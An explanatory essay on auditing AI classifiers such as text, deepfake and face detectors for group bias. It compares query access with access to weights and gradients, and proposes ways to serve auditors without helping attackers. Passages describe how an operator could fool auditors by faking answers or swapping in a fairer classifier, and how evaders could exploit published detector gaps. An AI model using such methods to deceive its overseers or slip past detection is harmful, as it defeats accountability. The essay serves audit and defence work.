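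Liang and colleagues attributed the false positives to low perplexity, which means a language model can easily predict the next word. Many detectors treat predictable text as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell to 11.77%. The rate for the American essays rose to 56.65% after ChatGPT simplified them. The second result is weaker evidence because the simplified essays contained ChatGPT's words, so some of the flags may have been justified. The first result doesn't have this problem, because the TOEFL essays drew fewer flags after ChatGPT edited them.

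The samples were small, but easily large enough to establish a gap of 56 points. A bigger weakness is that the two sets differed in other ways besides native language, including the writers' ages, the task and the source of the essays. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, argues that if detectors rate tightly regulated writing as more machine-like, part of a measured gap between groups may come from the conditions in which each group usually writes. The cause of the gap matters to anyone trying to fix the detector, though it makes no difference to a student who has been wrongly flagged.

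Later results differ. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that it had found a significant difference only for texts under its 300-word minimum. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems labelled English learners' essays as machine-written more often.

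Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias in Czech. They compared essays by 450 learners of Czech with 450 by native-speaking schoolchildren, and found that the learners' essays were less predictable, the opposite of the English result. Learners' smaller vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but their spelling and grammar mistakes make it less so. The researchers think the mistakes matter more in Czech because its word endings are more complicated.

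The evidence on Plagramme is rather thin. Plagramme flagged 2% of 100 essays by learners and 1% of 100 essays by native speakers. Samples of that size are large enough to reliably detect a rise from 1% to about 10%, but not a doubling. So the test rules out a gap like the one in the 2023 study, but not a smaller one.

Al Ali and colleagues also ran Plagramme on the original English essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is much lower than the 2023 average, but the gap between the two groups is still large, and it had almost no relation to how predictable the essays were. The essays have been public since 2023, so a developer could have trained on them, and the false positive rate on new TOEFL essays might be higher.

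Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided comparing different writers. They took 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers from an editing company, where one of the authors works, and compared each with its professionally edited version. On documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have written them, the false positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Editing made some detectors more suspicious and others less. For the unedited and edited versions, the rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% with Fast-DetectGPT and fell from 16.7% to 7.6% with one called MAGE. (The paper's tables disagree on the exact size of these changes, but not on their direction.)

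Each pair has the same content and author, so differences in topic can't explain the changes. But the study has no native writers, so it doesn't measure the gap between native and non-native writers. The 100% rate probably also reflects a default threshold that doesn't suit academic writing. The detector's scores might still rank human-written and AI-written texts fairly well.

The gap is probably smaller in the best current detectors because they produce so few false positives. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) sent 5,000 human-written abstracts to Pangram, which flagged one. The 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs up to 0.11%. If non-native speakers wrote at least a tenth of such abstracts, their rate can't be above 1.1%, even if every false positive fell on them. This limit may not hold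 for student essays.

### Other gaps in recent detectors

Despite that near-perfect false positive rate, Pangram's miss rate varied widely. The researchers had language models rewrite human abstracts, 400 for each model version, and counted a miss only when Pangram labelled the result fully human-written. Pangram missed 45.2% of health-science abstracts and 26.5% of social-science ones, with the life and physical sciences in between. The miss rate also depended strongly on which model version did the rewriting. A conference that screens papers this way would rarely accuse an honest author, but it would catch users of some models much more often than users of others.

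Dialect seems to matter too. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, ran four open detectors as black boxes on texts from 41 groups, at their default thresholds. Their paper reports precision and recall "only on the human-written texts", which can't be quite right, because on such a set precision would have to be 0% or 100%. If recall is the share of human-written texts that the detector labelled human, as their discussion implies, these are the false positive rates for short texts in two varieties of English:

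| Detector | African American Vernacular English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 80% | 65% |
| E5-small | 29% | 3% |
| Radar | 48% | 28% |
| ZipPy | 2% | 1% |

Three of the four detectors flagged the dialect much more often. ZipPy looks fair, but its precision of 0.50 suggests that it labelled nearly every text human, including the AI-written ones. A detector that flags almost nothing can have equal false positive rates across groups, so an auditor should also check how many AI-written texts it detects. On student essays, Desklib's false positive rate was 23% for English learners and 15% for others, again under this reading.

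Deepfake detectors have had similar problems. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that in 2021 Trinh and Liu found sizable differences in error rates between racial groups in three popular detectors, and that the training data consisted overwhelmingly of white faces. *TalkingHeadBench* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 81.58% on African American faces, 87.23% on Indian, 87.55% on white and 88.89% on Asian ones, with almost no difference between men and women. Reliably distinguishing the African American figure from the white one takes about 570 videos per group. By age, accuracy rose from 85.37% for people in their fifties to 94.12% for those in their sixties, then fell to 80.00% for those over seventy. Small groups could produce this erratic pattern by chance.

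*Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that the average AUROC reported for detectors is usually above 98%, yet EfficientNet-B4, an ordinary image network trained as a detector, had a gap of 8.3 points between skin tones. The gap is the largest difference between any two groups in the rate of either type of error. For combinations of gender and skin tone, two detectors designed to be fair had gaps of 12.1 and 9.5 points, and the paper's own method had a gap of 1.46 points. The gap between combined groups can never be smaller than the gap for one attribute alone, because a group's error rate is an average over its subgroups. A developer who equalises error rates by skin tone may therefore leave larger gaps between combined groups.

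### When the labels are missing

An auditor of text detectors needs texts known to be human-written, and these have been hard to find since late 2022. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts. Neither flagged any from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of these flags may be correct and others mistaken, but an auditor can't tell which by running more queries.

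Older texts avoid this problem but may differ from today's. People now write about other subjects, and some have picked up phrases from chatbots, so a detector that never flags abstracts from 2014 could still flag one that a person wrote in 2026. The auditor could instead pay people to write under supervision. This would make the labels certain, but collecting 2,300 texts per group would be expensive.

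The correct label is sometimes disputed. In the same study, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts after an AI tool had lightly edited them, and GPTZero flagged 38%. These flags are errors only if the rules allow such editing. Non-native speakers have more reason to use it, so the decision to allow it could create or remove a gap in error rates between them and native speakers.

Outsiders also often lack information about who belongs to which group. Chambers and Kelley tested whether detectors flag autistic writers more often. They had no diagnoses, so they compared posts from autism forums on Reddit with posts from general forums, 59,947 in all. OpenAI's old detector for GPT-2 flagged 1.9% of the autism forum posts and 1.5% of the general forum posts. After they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. Detecting a difference between 1.5% and 1.9% takes about 16,400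 posts per group, so a much smaller study would probably have missed it.

Misplaced people usually make a gap look smaller. If a share a of the first group really belongs in the second, and a share b of the second belongs in the first, then

measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

With 20% of each group misplaced, a true gap of 0.67 points would appear as 0.4. The formula assumes that the misplaced people are typical of the group they really belong to. This is doubtful when another classifier assigns the groups, as in *TalkingHeadBench*, because both classifiers may fail on the same faces, and the measured gap could then be either too large or too small.

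### Test sets and real traffic

Even a well-labelled test set can give misleading results if the detector is then used on different material. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* set its detectors' thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on benchmark texts, but the rates on real web pages were higher. The errors also clustered by website, probably because the detector was reacting to page templates.

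Clustering makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If an auditor takes m pages from each site and errors on pages from the same site have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is the total number of pages divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten pages per site and a correlation of 0.3, 2,300 pages give about as much information as 620 independent pages. The same formula applies to several essays by one student or several frames from one video.

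An outsider generally can't see the real traffic. The operator can, but doesn't know its true labels. A sensible compromise is for the operator to publish the traffic's mix of languages, lengths and file types, and for the auditor to weight the test results to match.

### Thresholds, updates and permission

Microsoft's and Face++'s classifiers returned only "male" or "female". Buolamwini and Gebru objected that this keeps users from working out the error rates at any other threshold.

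Customers may also use a stricter or looser rule than the one the auditor tested. GPTZero labels a text "AI", "mixed" or "human" and gives a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested it on college application essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives for the "AI" label. Counting "mixed" as AI and accepting lower confidence raised the false positive rate about tenfold. A university that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating is in effect using a different detector, which needs its own audit.

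A hosted service can change without notice. If an auditor tests one group in March and another in April, an update in between can create or hide a gap in the results. Mixing the groups in every batch prevents this. The auditor can also resubmit a fixed set of inputs each week. A changed answer suggests an update or some randomness in the system, but unchanged labels don't rule out an update. An old audit is also weak evidence about the current version. For example, the 2017 error rates for gender classification were out of date within seven months.

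Some companies' terms of service forbid automated testing or the publication of results. In 2020, a US federal court ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that researchers who planned to test hiring websites for discrimination would not commit a computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms, though the sites can still close their accounts. A company that expects a bad result also has little reason to give researchers access to a private interface. Al Ali and colleagues depended on Plagramme for access to its programming interface, which wasn't public, and they tested at most 100 documents from each collection because of Plagramme's constraints.

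### Finding a gap without finding its cause

Once someone has thought of an explanation, an auditor can test it with queries by changing one thing about an input, such as the spelling or the length, and submitting it again. Park and colleagues did this with manuscripts.

Explaining a bias correctly is harder than measuring it. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, found that they flagged short human-written texts because text lengths in the training data were imbalanced. An outsider could have noticed the pattern through queries, but would have needed the training data to find its source.

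Al Ali and colleagues found a stranger case in a Czech detector they had trained themselves. It wrongly flagged 47.6% of the learners' essays and only 28.4% of the native schoolchildren's, which looked like clear bias. But the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces, and the detector apparently associated this rare character with human writing. When the researchers replaced the non-breaking spaces with ordinary ones, the false positive rate for the native speakers rose to 57.6%, higher than for the learners. Anyone with query access could have run this test, but few would have thought to.

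## What do weights and gradients add to a bias audit?

With the weights of the Czech detector, an auditor could have computed how much its score depended on each piece of text, and so might have noticed the non-breaking spaces. Measuring the false positive rates didn't require the weights, since anyone with query access could do it. Access to a classifier's internals mostly helps auditors find and explain biases, and helps much less with measuring a bias they already suspect.

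### More access or more queries

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this with an automated auditor. They trained 1,650 small neural networks, each on 5,000 artificial examples, to accept or reject an input of five numbers, one of which was a yes-or-no group membership. The training penalised differences between the groups in some networks and rewarded them in others, so the biases varied widely. The auditor had to estimate each network's demographic parity gap, the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates.

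The automated auditor was another neural network, called a probe. The researchers trained it on 1,155 of the classifiers, giving it the true gap for each, and tested it on 253 others. For each estimate, the probe received between 4 and 100 inputs, half from each group, along with the classifier's responses. At the lowest level of access, a response was only the label. The next level added the score, and further levels added the classifier's three hidden layers, which are the lists of numbers it computes between the input and the score.

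More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. On this scale, a gap of 1 means the classifier accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. With 100 queries and a large probe, the labels alone gave fairly accurate estimates, and the hidden layers added little.

The reason is that the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information that the audit needs. The error comes from having too few of them. Suppose that a classifier accepts about half of each group, and an auditor simply counts the labels on n inputs, half from each group. The standard error of the measured gap is then

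√(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n

which is 0.5 for 4 queries, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. The hidden layers for 100 inputs show how the classifier handled those inputs, but not which other inputs it would accept.

A larger probe also helped, by 0.02 to 0.10, but this result probably matters less outside the experiment, because an auditor who counts labels needs hardly any computing power. In the main version of the experiment, the probe received 5,450 numbers for every 100 queries, and the smallest probes were limited to one neuron per layer to process them.

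The weights may be most useful because they let an auditor run 10,000 inputs on a private copy without paying for them or reaching a query limit. Goyal and colleagues' experiment did not test this advantage either, because they gave the probe the same number of queries at every level of access and left access to the weights themselves for future work. With a detector as expensive as Pangram, a private copy could save thousands of dollars, but the auditor would still have to find the texts and establish who wrote them.

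The size of these effects may not carry over to real classifiers. A photograph has thousands of times as many input values as these networks take, and a real auditor doesn't have a thousand similar classifiers with known gaps to learn from. The study also measured only demographic parity. But the argument about averages doesn't depend on the size of the network, and it also applies to false positive and false negative rates.

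### When the operator gives false answers

All of this assumes that the answers are genuine. Suppose a hiring tool accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B, and the operator knows which queries come from an auditor. If the operator changes 200 of group B's rejections to acceptances, the measured gap falls from 20 percentage points to zero. The auditor could send more queries, but would only measure the false result more precisely.

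Goyal and colleagues simulated a similar deception with another 1,500 small classifiers. For half of the answers, the operator secretly returned the classifier's response to a different input, choosing the one closest to the auditor's input among those with the opposite label and a similar level of confidence. The researchers then tested whether a probe could distinguish the false answers from the honest ones on classifiers that were not used to train it.

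With labels alone, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance, regardless of how many queries it was trained on. "Accept" is a possible answer to any application, so the probe can't detect that a label came from a different application unless it can predict the classifier's answer. Adding the score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, plausibly because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers lose.

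These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is too low to accuse an operator on the basis of one answer. But the average includes probes trained on very few queries, and results improved with more queries, up to about 100 per classifier. An auditor could also combine evidence from many answers.

How well this works depends on how carefully the operator lies. In a variant of the test, the operator picked the nearest input with the opposite label, regardless of confidence. Such inputs tend to be close to the decision boundary, so their scores were unusually near the threshold, and the score alone was enough to detect the lies almost perfectly.

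A more thorough operator could also defeat the hidden-layer test by training a second, fairer classifier and using it only for auditors. The hidden layers would match the submitted inputs because the second classifier had processed them. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers is harder than flipping a label, which is true when an operator falsifies individual answers but not when it substitutes a whole classifier.

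An auditor with only labels can still catch false answers in other ways. Cen and Alur describe "sock puppet" audits, in which auditors use software to pose as ordinary users. If the system rejects an application from an ordinary account but accepts the same application from the auditor's, the auditor has evidence of a problem without seeing any internals, although an update or randomness in the system could also explain the difference. This approach requires a service open to the public, so it wouldn't work on a hiring tool that runs inside a company.

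An auditor who has the weights can run the classifier themselves, so the operator can't change individual answers. But the auditor then needs proof that the weights are from the classifier actually in use.

### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have a model's weights and gradients, as well as "outside-the-box" information such as training data, documentation and internal test results. They are responding partly to companies that prefer to grant less access. In 2021, for example, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

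Their central objection is that a system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure, but can't rule out failures without further assumptions. This is a serious problem when looking for an unknown bias, but much less serious when comparing error rates between two named groups, because a random sample from each group gives a reliable estimate of its error rate, no matter how complicated the classifier is. The only further assumption needed for that comparison is that the sample represents the people or texts in question.

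Casper and colleagues also point out that many query attacks slowly estimate a gradient that someone with the weights could compute directly. The same is true when auditors search for failures. Computing the gradient directly helps them find a bad case, but it doesn't help them average over a random sample, which requires no search.

One argument for deeper access does affect the measurement of a known gap. Developers who know which tests an auditor will run can change the system's behaviour on those tests and leave the underlying flaw in place. They don't have to falsify any answers, because the deployed classifier does give the right labels on the test cases. Deeper access might expose the flaw, but so might a new set of test inputs, which is usually easier to get.

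The argument that access helps with diagnosis is stronger. An auditor who can only query a system can't test its parts separately, for example to find out whether a biased decision came from the classifier or from a filter in front of it. Explanations based on changing inputs and observing the output often miss the real cause. With the weights, an auditor can examine the hidden layers to see what information the classifier has kept.

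Casper and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that might flatter its users' political views. If nothing in the model's internal state revealed whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against such flattery than any number of examples. Similarly, if a classifier's last hidden layer contains no information about a person's sex, its predicted label can't contain any either, so the demographic parity gap between men and women must be zero.

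In practice, an auditor can only report that a particular probe failed to find information about a person's sex, and a better probe might succeed. Finding it wouldn't prove bias either, because the classifier may represent sex without using it. A zero parity gap also doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and still developing.

Casper and colleagues disagree with Cen and Alur less than it first appears. Cen and Alur call queries the minimum for a meaningful audit and say that some audits need more. Casper and colleagues ask for deeper access when an audit requires more scrutiny. Queries are usually enough for a regulator to find out whether a detector wrongly flags one group more often than another. Assurance that the detector has no serious bias of any kind requires more than queries, and even the weights may not be enough.

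### Using gradients to search for discrimination

Gradients have been most useful in searches for individual discrimination, in which an auditor looks for two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but receive different labels. *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), a method that uses the classifier's gradients to find such pairs.

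Suppose a bank approves a loan when this score reaches 0.70:

score = 0.45 × income band + 0.20 × years in job + 0.01 × number of accounts + 0.10 × sex

where sex is coded as 0 or 1. An applicant in income band 0, with one year in the job and no accounts, scores 0.20 or 0.30 depending on sex. The bank rejects both versions, so this applicant reveals nothing. But the gradient shows that income has the largest effect. Raising it by one band gives scores of 0.65 and 0.75, and now the bank rejects one version and approves the other.

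This is the global phase of ADF. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) describes it as moving an input step by step towards the decision boundary, where changing the protected attribute is most likely to change the label. In the local phase, ADF looks for more pairs near the ones it has found, this time using the gradient to find changes that have little effect on the output. In the example, the applicant could have one to four accounts and the decision would still depend on sex. With five accounts, the bank would approve both versions.

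An evasion attack uses the same gradient. In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, an extended version of the work, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) present the fast gradient sign method as background and say that such attacks inspired their approach. An auditor uses the value of 0.45 to find a case where sex decides the outcome, while a dishonest applicant could use it to work out that income is the best thing to lie about. An interface that returns input gradients to an auditor would therefore be just as useful to an attacker.

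### Is gradient search better than querying?

The 2020 paper reports that ADF found 25 times as many discriminatory inputs as earlier methods and took between a seventh and a half as long. The extended version tested ADF on tables of personal data and on text. The main alternatives for tables, AEQUITAS and Symbolic Generation (SG), needed only queries. AEQUITAS samples inputs at random and then searches around the ones that reveal discrimination. SG builds a simple approximation of the classifier around an input and uses it to choose which inputs to try next.

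These competing methods were designed mostly for simpler classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues say the methods perform far worse on deep networks. So the comparison doesn't show whether ADF did better because it had access to the weights or because it used a better search strategy.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide a better test in *MAFT*. Their method follows the same procedure as EIDIG, a faster successor to ADF, but estimates the gradient from the classifier's output probabilities. For an input with n attributes, it runs the classifier on the original and on n copies, each with one attribute slightly changed. They compared the methods on 14 benchmarks from seven datasets.

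| Method | Access needed | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADF, tables | Weights | AEQUITAS | About 24 times as many discriminatory inputs, about twice as fast |
| ADF, text | Weights | Random changes | 2.68 times as many in the same time |
| MAFT, tables | Scores | AEQUITAS | About 14.7 times as effective |
| MAFT, tables | Scores | ADF | About 8% more effective |
| MAFT, tables | Scores | EIDIG | About the same |

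Having the weights therefore gives an auditor little advantage on tables of personal data, provided that the operator returns scores. Each gradient estimate takes only 14 scored inputs on the Census Income dataset, a common test with 13 attributes per person, but would take 150,529 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. MAFT also saves time by submitting the altered copies as a batch, but this doesn't save money for an auditor who pays for each input.

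This method wouldn't work with labels alone, and an interface that accepts only whole numbers, for example, might not allow the small input changes the method needs. *Latent Imitator* (2023) doesn't use the target's gradients. It builds a surrogate for the target's decision boundary and looks for discriminatory inputs near it, much as an attacker would prepare a transfer attack.

### What the discriminatory pairs mean

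The number of pairs that a search finds is a poor measure of how common discrimination is. The five pairs in the loan example differ only in the number of accounts and all come from the same flaw. ADF also searches where pairs are likely to be, so it can't estimate how often they occur among real applicants. An auditor can estimate that rate by sampling applicants at random, flipping the protected attribute for each one and counting the changed labels. This takes two queries per applicant and no gradients. THEMIS, an early tool, uses this method.

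Developers have a better reason to want many pairs, because they can retrain the classifier on them, which is similar to adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues report that retraining reduced discrimination by an average of 57.2% on tabular data and 60.2% on text.

Some of the inputs may describe people who could not exist. A search that treats age and years of work experience as separate numbers might produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. ADF keeps each value within its permitted range, but the combination may still be implausible. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that searches using the weights often fail to produce natural examples. A regulator would have good reason to discount a bias that appears only for applicants who could not exist.

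Individual discrimination also differs from a gap between groups. If a bank removes sex from the form, the loan classifier can't treat two applicants differently when they differ only in sex. It could still approve fewer women because of income or years in the job. Conversely, a classifier could wrongly favour men in some cases and women in equally many others. An auditor would then find many pairs of applicants treated differently because of sex, but no difference in approval rates.

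Photographs have no field for sex or skin colour that an auditor can flip. Using the gradient to change the pixels would produce an evasion attack, which can fool a classifier on faces from any group without revealing a social bias. An auditor would need realistic pairs of faces that differ in only one respect, and the weights don't provide these. Text is easier. The extended version of ADF swaps words such as the names of countries or ethnic groups, and otherwise replaces words only with others of similar meaning.

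A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a classifier is fair. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) makes this point about its own search of 25 networks. With access to the weights, verification tools can translate a small network into mathematical constraints and try to prove that no discriminatory pair exists, which queries alone normally can't do. These proofs can take too long to finish, which leaves the question open.

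### When records or training data would help more

The weights don't determine a classifier's demographic parity gap, because the gap also depends on who applies. Suppose a hiring tool accepts 50% of applicants with a degree and 10% of those without one, regardless of sex. If 80% of the men and 40% of the women who apply have degrees, the acceptance rates are

men: 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 42%

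women: 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 26%

At another company, 60% of each group might have degrees. The same tool would then accept 34% of each group, leaving no gap. An auditor with the weights but no information about the applicants couldn't tell the two companies apart, but records of past decisions would show the difference.

Cen and Alur reach a similar conclusion about New York's Local Law 144. The law concerns differences in outcomes, which auditors measure as rates. Once auditors know what the applicants are like, it isn't clear that they need more than queries. Records may also show what happened after the tool made its recommendation. The city's rules don't specify whether an audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process, and the weights wouldn't help auditors assess people's decisions.

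The disadvantage of records is that the operator can influence which ones the auditor sees. The rules let employers leave out some periods if they disclose the omission. Cen and Alur explain that if the auditor has to prove bias, an employer benefits from releasing as little as possible. For example, an auditor needs about 134 records per group to reliably detect the gap between 42% and 26%, by the usual sample-size formula. With 50 per group, the auditor would miss the gap about 60% of the time. If the employer had to prove that the tool was fair, it would have a reason to release more.

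Auditors can use training data to answer other questions that they can't easily answer from the weights. For example, a list of Plagramme's training texts would show whether it was trained on the published TOEFL essays. The data can also show why a bias arose. The Kazakh detectors, for instance, flagged short texts because of an imbalance in text lengths. Casper and colleagues add that if auditors knew a developer had relied on judgements from an unrepresentative group, they would know which social biases to look for.

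Even a description of the system can suggest a better test. Cen and Alur give the example of a hiring system that sorts applicants into job categories and then scores each category with a different algorithm. An auditor who knew this could check whether the system sends equally qualified men and women to different categories. Someone who had only the weights of one scoring algorithm would miss a bias in the sorting, because the sorting happens before that algorithm receives the application.

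## How can auditors get access that attackers do not?

NIST, the US standards institute, has tested face-recognition software for years without anyone publishing the weights. It runs each developer's software on its own computers, using photographs the developers never see, and publishes the error rates. Outsiders can read the results but can't query the software.

### How NIST tests face recognition

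For one of its evaluations, NIST asks developers for pre-compiled software libraries to test. Developers sign their software with a private key so that NIST can check who sent it, and encrypt it so that nobody else can read it in transit. Compiled software is hard to read, but it must contain the model's weights to run, so developers have to trust NIST not to reverse-engineer it.

A face-recognition algorithm compares two photographs and returns a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person. Buolamwini and Gebru tested a different task, labelling a face male or female. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complain that such studies were widely cited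 as evidence against face recognition, though they hadn't evaluated it.

Their own test covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from US government collections. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and false negative rates usually by a factor of less than 3. On photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. But a few algorithms for searching databases showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

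NIST still publishes such figures. The table in *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, gives each algorithm's lowest and highest false positive rates among 50 groups defined by region of birth, age and sex. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) gives the example of an algorithm dated March 2023. At the same threshold, it wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65 but only about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, a difference of more than 200 times. One algorithm doesn't represent all of them, but Grother reports that most algorithms submitted since 2019 still have false positive rates that depend on demographics.

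### What the tests leave out

These rates describe comparisons between two photographs. A shop or police force usually compares one face with a whole database, so the number of errors also depends on who is in it. Grother gives an example with two groups. The chance of a false match is 1 in 100,000 for two people in group A and 1 in 10 million for two people in group B, and people never match across groups. The database holds 20,000 people from A and 80,000 from B. If the system searches for 1,000 people from each group who aren't in the database, the expected numbers of false matches are

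group A: 1,000 × 20,000 × 0.00001 = 200

group B: 1,000 × 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 8

If the database held 2,000 people from A and 98,000 from B, the same algorithm would produce about 20 false matches for A and 10 for B. A laboratory can measure the algorithm's false match rate for each group, but the operator determines how many people from each group are in the database.

Grother and colleagues show that very small images and turned heads can raise the false match rate, but they used no images from the internet or video surveillance. Many systems also have a person review the matches, and reviewers make mistakes too. Grother and colleagues tested prototypes that weren't necessarily available as products, and they didn't investigate what caused the differences. They advise each system's owner to measure the algorithm in use on the images it actually receives, and they stress that their tests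 are not a certification.

A laboratory could test detectors of AI-generated images in the same way, but its secret images would go out of date faster because new image generators appear every few months. The laboratory would have to keep adding images from the new generators to measure how often a detector misses them.

### Could a query quota tell auditors from attackers?

Few classifiers are tested by a laboratory like NIST's, so most auditors have to send queries to the operator. An ordinary query limit would stop auditors before it stopped attackers, because comparing two groups can take about 4,600 texts.

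However, auditors and attackers send different queries. An auditor measuring a gap can choose every input in advance, and the inputs are unrelated to each other. Most query attacks submit many slightly altered copies of one input and use each answer to choose the next copy. An operator could therefore give approved auditors a large quota on the condition that they submit all their inputs in one batch. The operator would reject batches with many near-copies and return all the results together. If an account could submit one batch a month, an attack that needed 328 answers in sequence would take 27 years.

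The operator could also return only the number of flagged texts in each group. Two counts between 0 and 2,300 are enough to calculate the gap between the groups, and they give at most about 22 bits of information, compared with up to 4,600 bits from separate labels for 4,600 texts. Returning counts also stops an attacker from using exact scores to solve for the private head of a classifier built on a public backbone.

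Someone could still try to infer a single label by submitting a group of texts twice, leaving one text out the second time, and comparing the counts. Adding random noise to the counts makes this harder. If a detector flags 2% of 2,300 texts, the expected count is 46, with a standard deviation of about 7 from chance alone. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 raises the total to only about 8, but it hides the effect of one text unless the attacker can repeat the comparison many times.

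This arrangement would work well for measuring a known gap, but it has several weaknesses:

- **Paired tests look like attacks.** An auditor may submit the same job application under two names, or the same face with several skin tones. The operator could allow one near-copy of each input, but a test with six skin tones and two sexes needs 12 versions, and some query attacks succeed within that many tries. Submitting everything at once wouldn't prevent all of these successes, since some come from a well-chosen starting pattern rather than from earlier answers. It would be safer to return only the number of pairs whose labels differ.
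- **Auditors also search adaptively.** Someone looking for an unknown bias has to use each answer to choose the next input, just as an attacker does. No rule based on the pattern of queries can reliably separate them.
- **Counts hide the cause of errors.** An auditor who sees only totals can't notice that the errors come from one website, or that a detector is reacting to non-breaking spaces. The auditor also can't check whether the operator reported the right total.
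- **Accounts can fall into the wrong hands.** An attacker with a stolen login gets whatever the auditor would have got. This is a serious problem if the interface returns scores, but much less serious if it returns only noisy counts for large groups.

Publishing audit results can also help evaders. Anyone who has read that Plagramme misses far more Czech texts from Llama 3.1 than from GPT-4o mini can switch to Llama without sending any queries. Auditors could tell the operator first and delay publishing the details, as security researchers often do with software flaws. They have less reason to delay results on false positives, which show who is wrongly accused rather than which generated texts get through.

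None of these restrictions would stop a transfer attack, which may need only one submission.

### Deeper access without releasing the weights

Some audits need more than a classifier's labels or scores, for example to find out why it makes more errors on one group. An operator can let auditors work with the weights without giving them a copy.

| Arrangement | What can leak | Main costs | Who has to be trusted |
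|---|---|---|---|
| Work at the operator's offices | What auditors remember, such as the name of the backbone | Travel, staff time and supervised computers | The auditors, to keep secrets; the operator, to show them the right system |
| Research interface that runs the auditor's code | Anything the code can hide in its results | Building the interface and reviewing each program | The operator, to run the code honestly; its reviewers, to catch misuse |
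| Secure hardware | The permitted results, and more if someone breaks the protection | Suitable processors and specialist staff | The chip's manufacturer and whoever has the machine |

Working on site doesn't guarantee auditors much access. Goyal and colleagues describe how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices in 2026 investigating a breach by its AI agents. The researchers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A similar agreement for a bias audit could prevent auditors from investigating an unexpected disparity or publishing it.

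Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over resources. A company that refuses to show a classifier's internals might offer more queries or computing power instead. That would be a good trade for an auditor measuring a demographic gap, but a worse one for an auditor who suspects that the answers to those queries are false.

A research interface lets auditors write code to study a model without seeing its weights. The non-profit OpenMined has developed software for this, originally to protect private data. A researcher tests the code on made-up data in the same format as the real data. The owner then reviews the code, runs it on the real data, and returns only the approved results.

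It is hard to decide how much output an auditor's code should be allowed to return. A private linear head on a public ResNet-50, for example, has only 2,049 parameters, which take up about 4 kilobytes at two bytes each. The auditor's code could hide them in an ordinary-looking table of results. Copying all the weights of a fully fine-tuned network would take more than 40 megabytes, which a limit on the size of the results could easily prevent.

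Gradients need similar care, because the fast gradient sign method uses only their signs. An auditor studying errors on faces may only want to know whether the classifier depends more on the skin, hair or background. The interface could return the average size of the gradient in each region, without the signs. An attacker with the same access would learn which regions matter but not which way to change the pixels.

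With secure hardware, neither side has to show its files to the other. The processor keeps the weights and the auditor's test images encrypted in memory. Before sending the images, the auditor requests a signed statement from the processor of which software and weights it has loaded, a step called attestation. The extra computing time can be small. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and co-authors measured a slowdown below 7% for most typical language-model queries on an NVIDIA H100, a processor with this protection.

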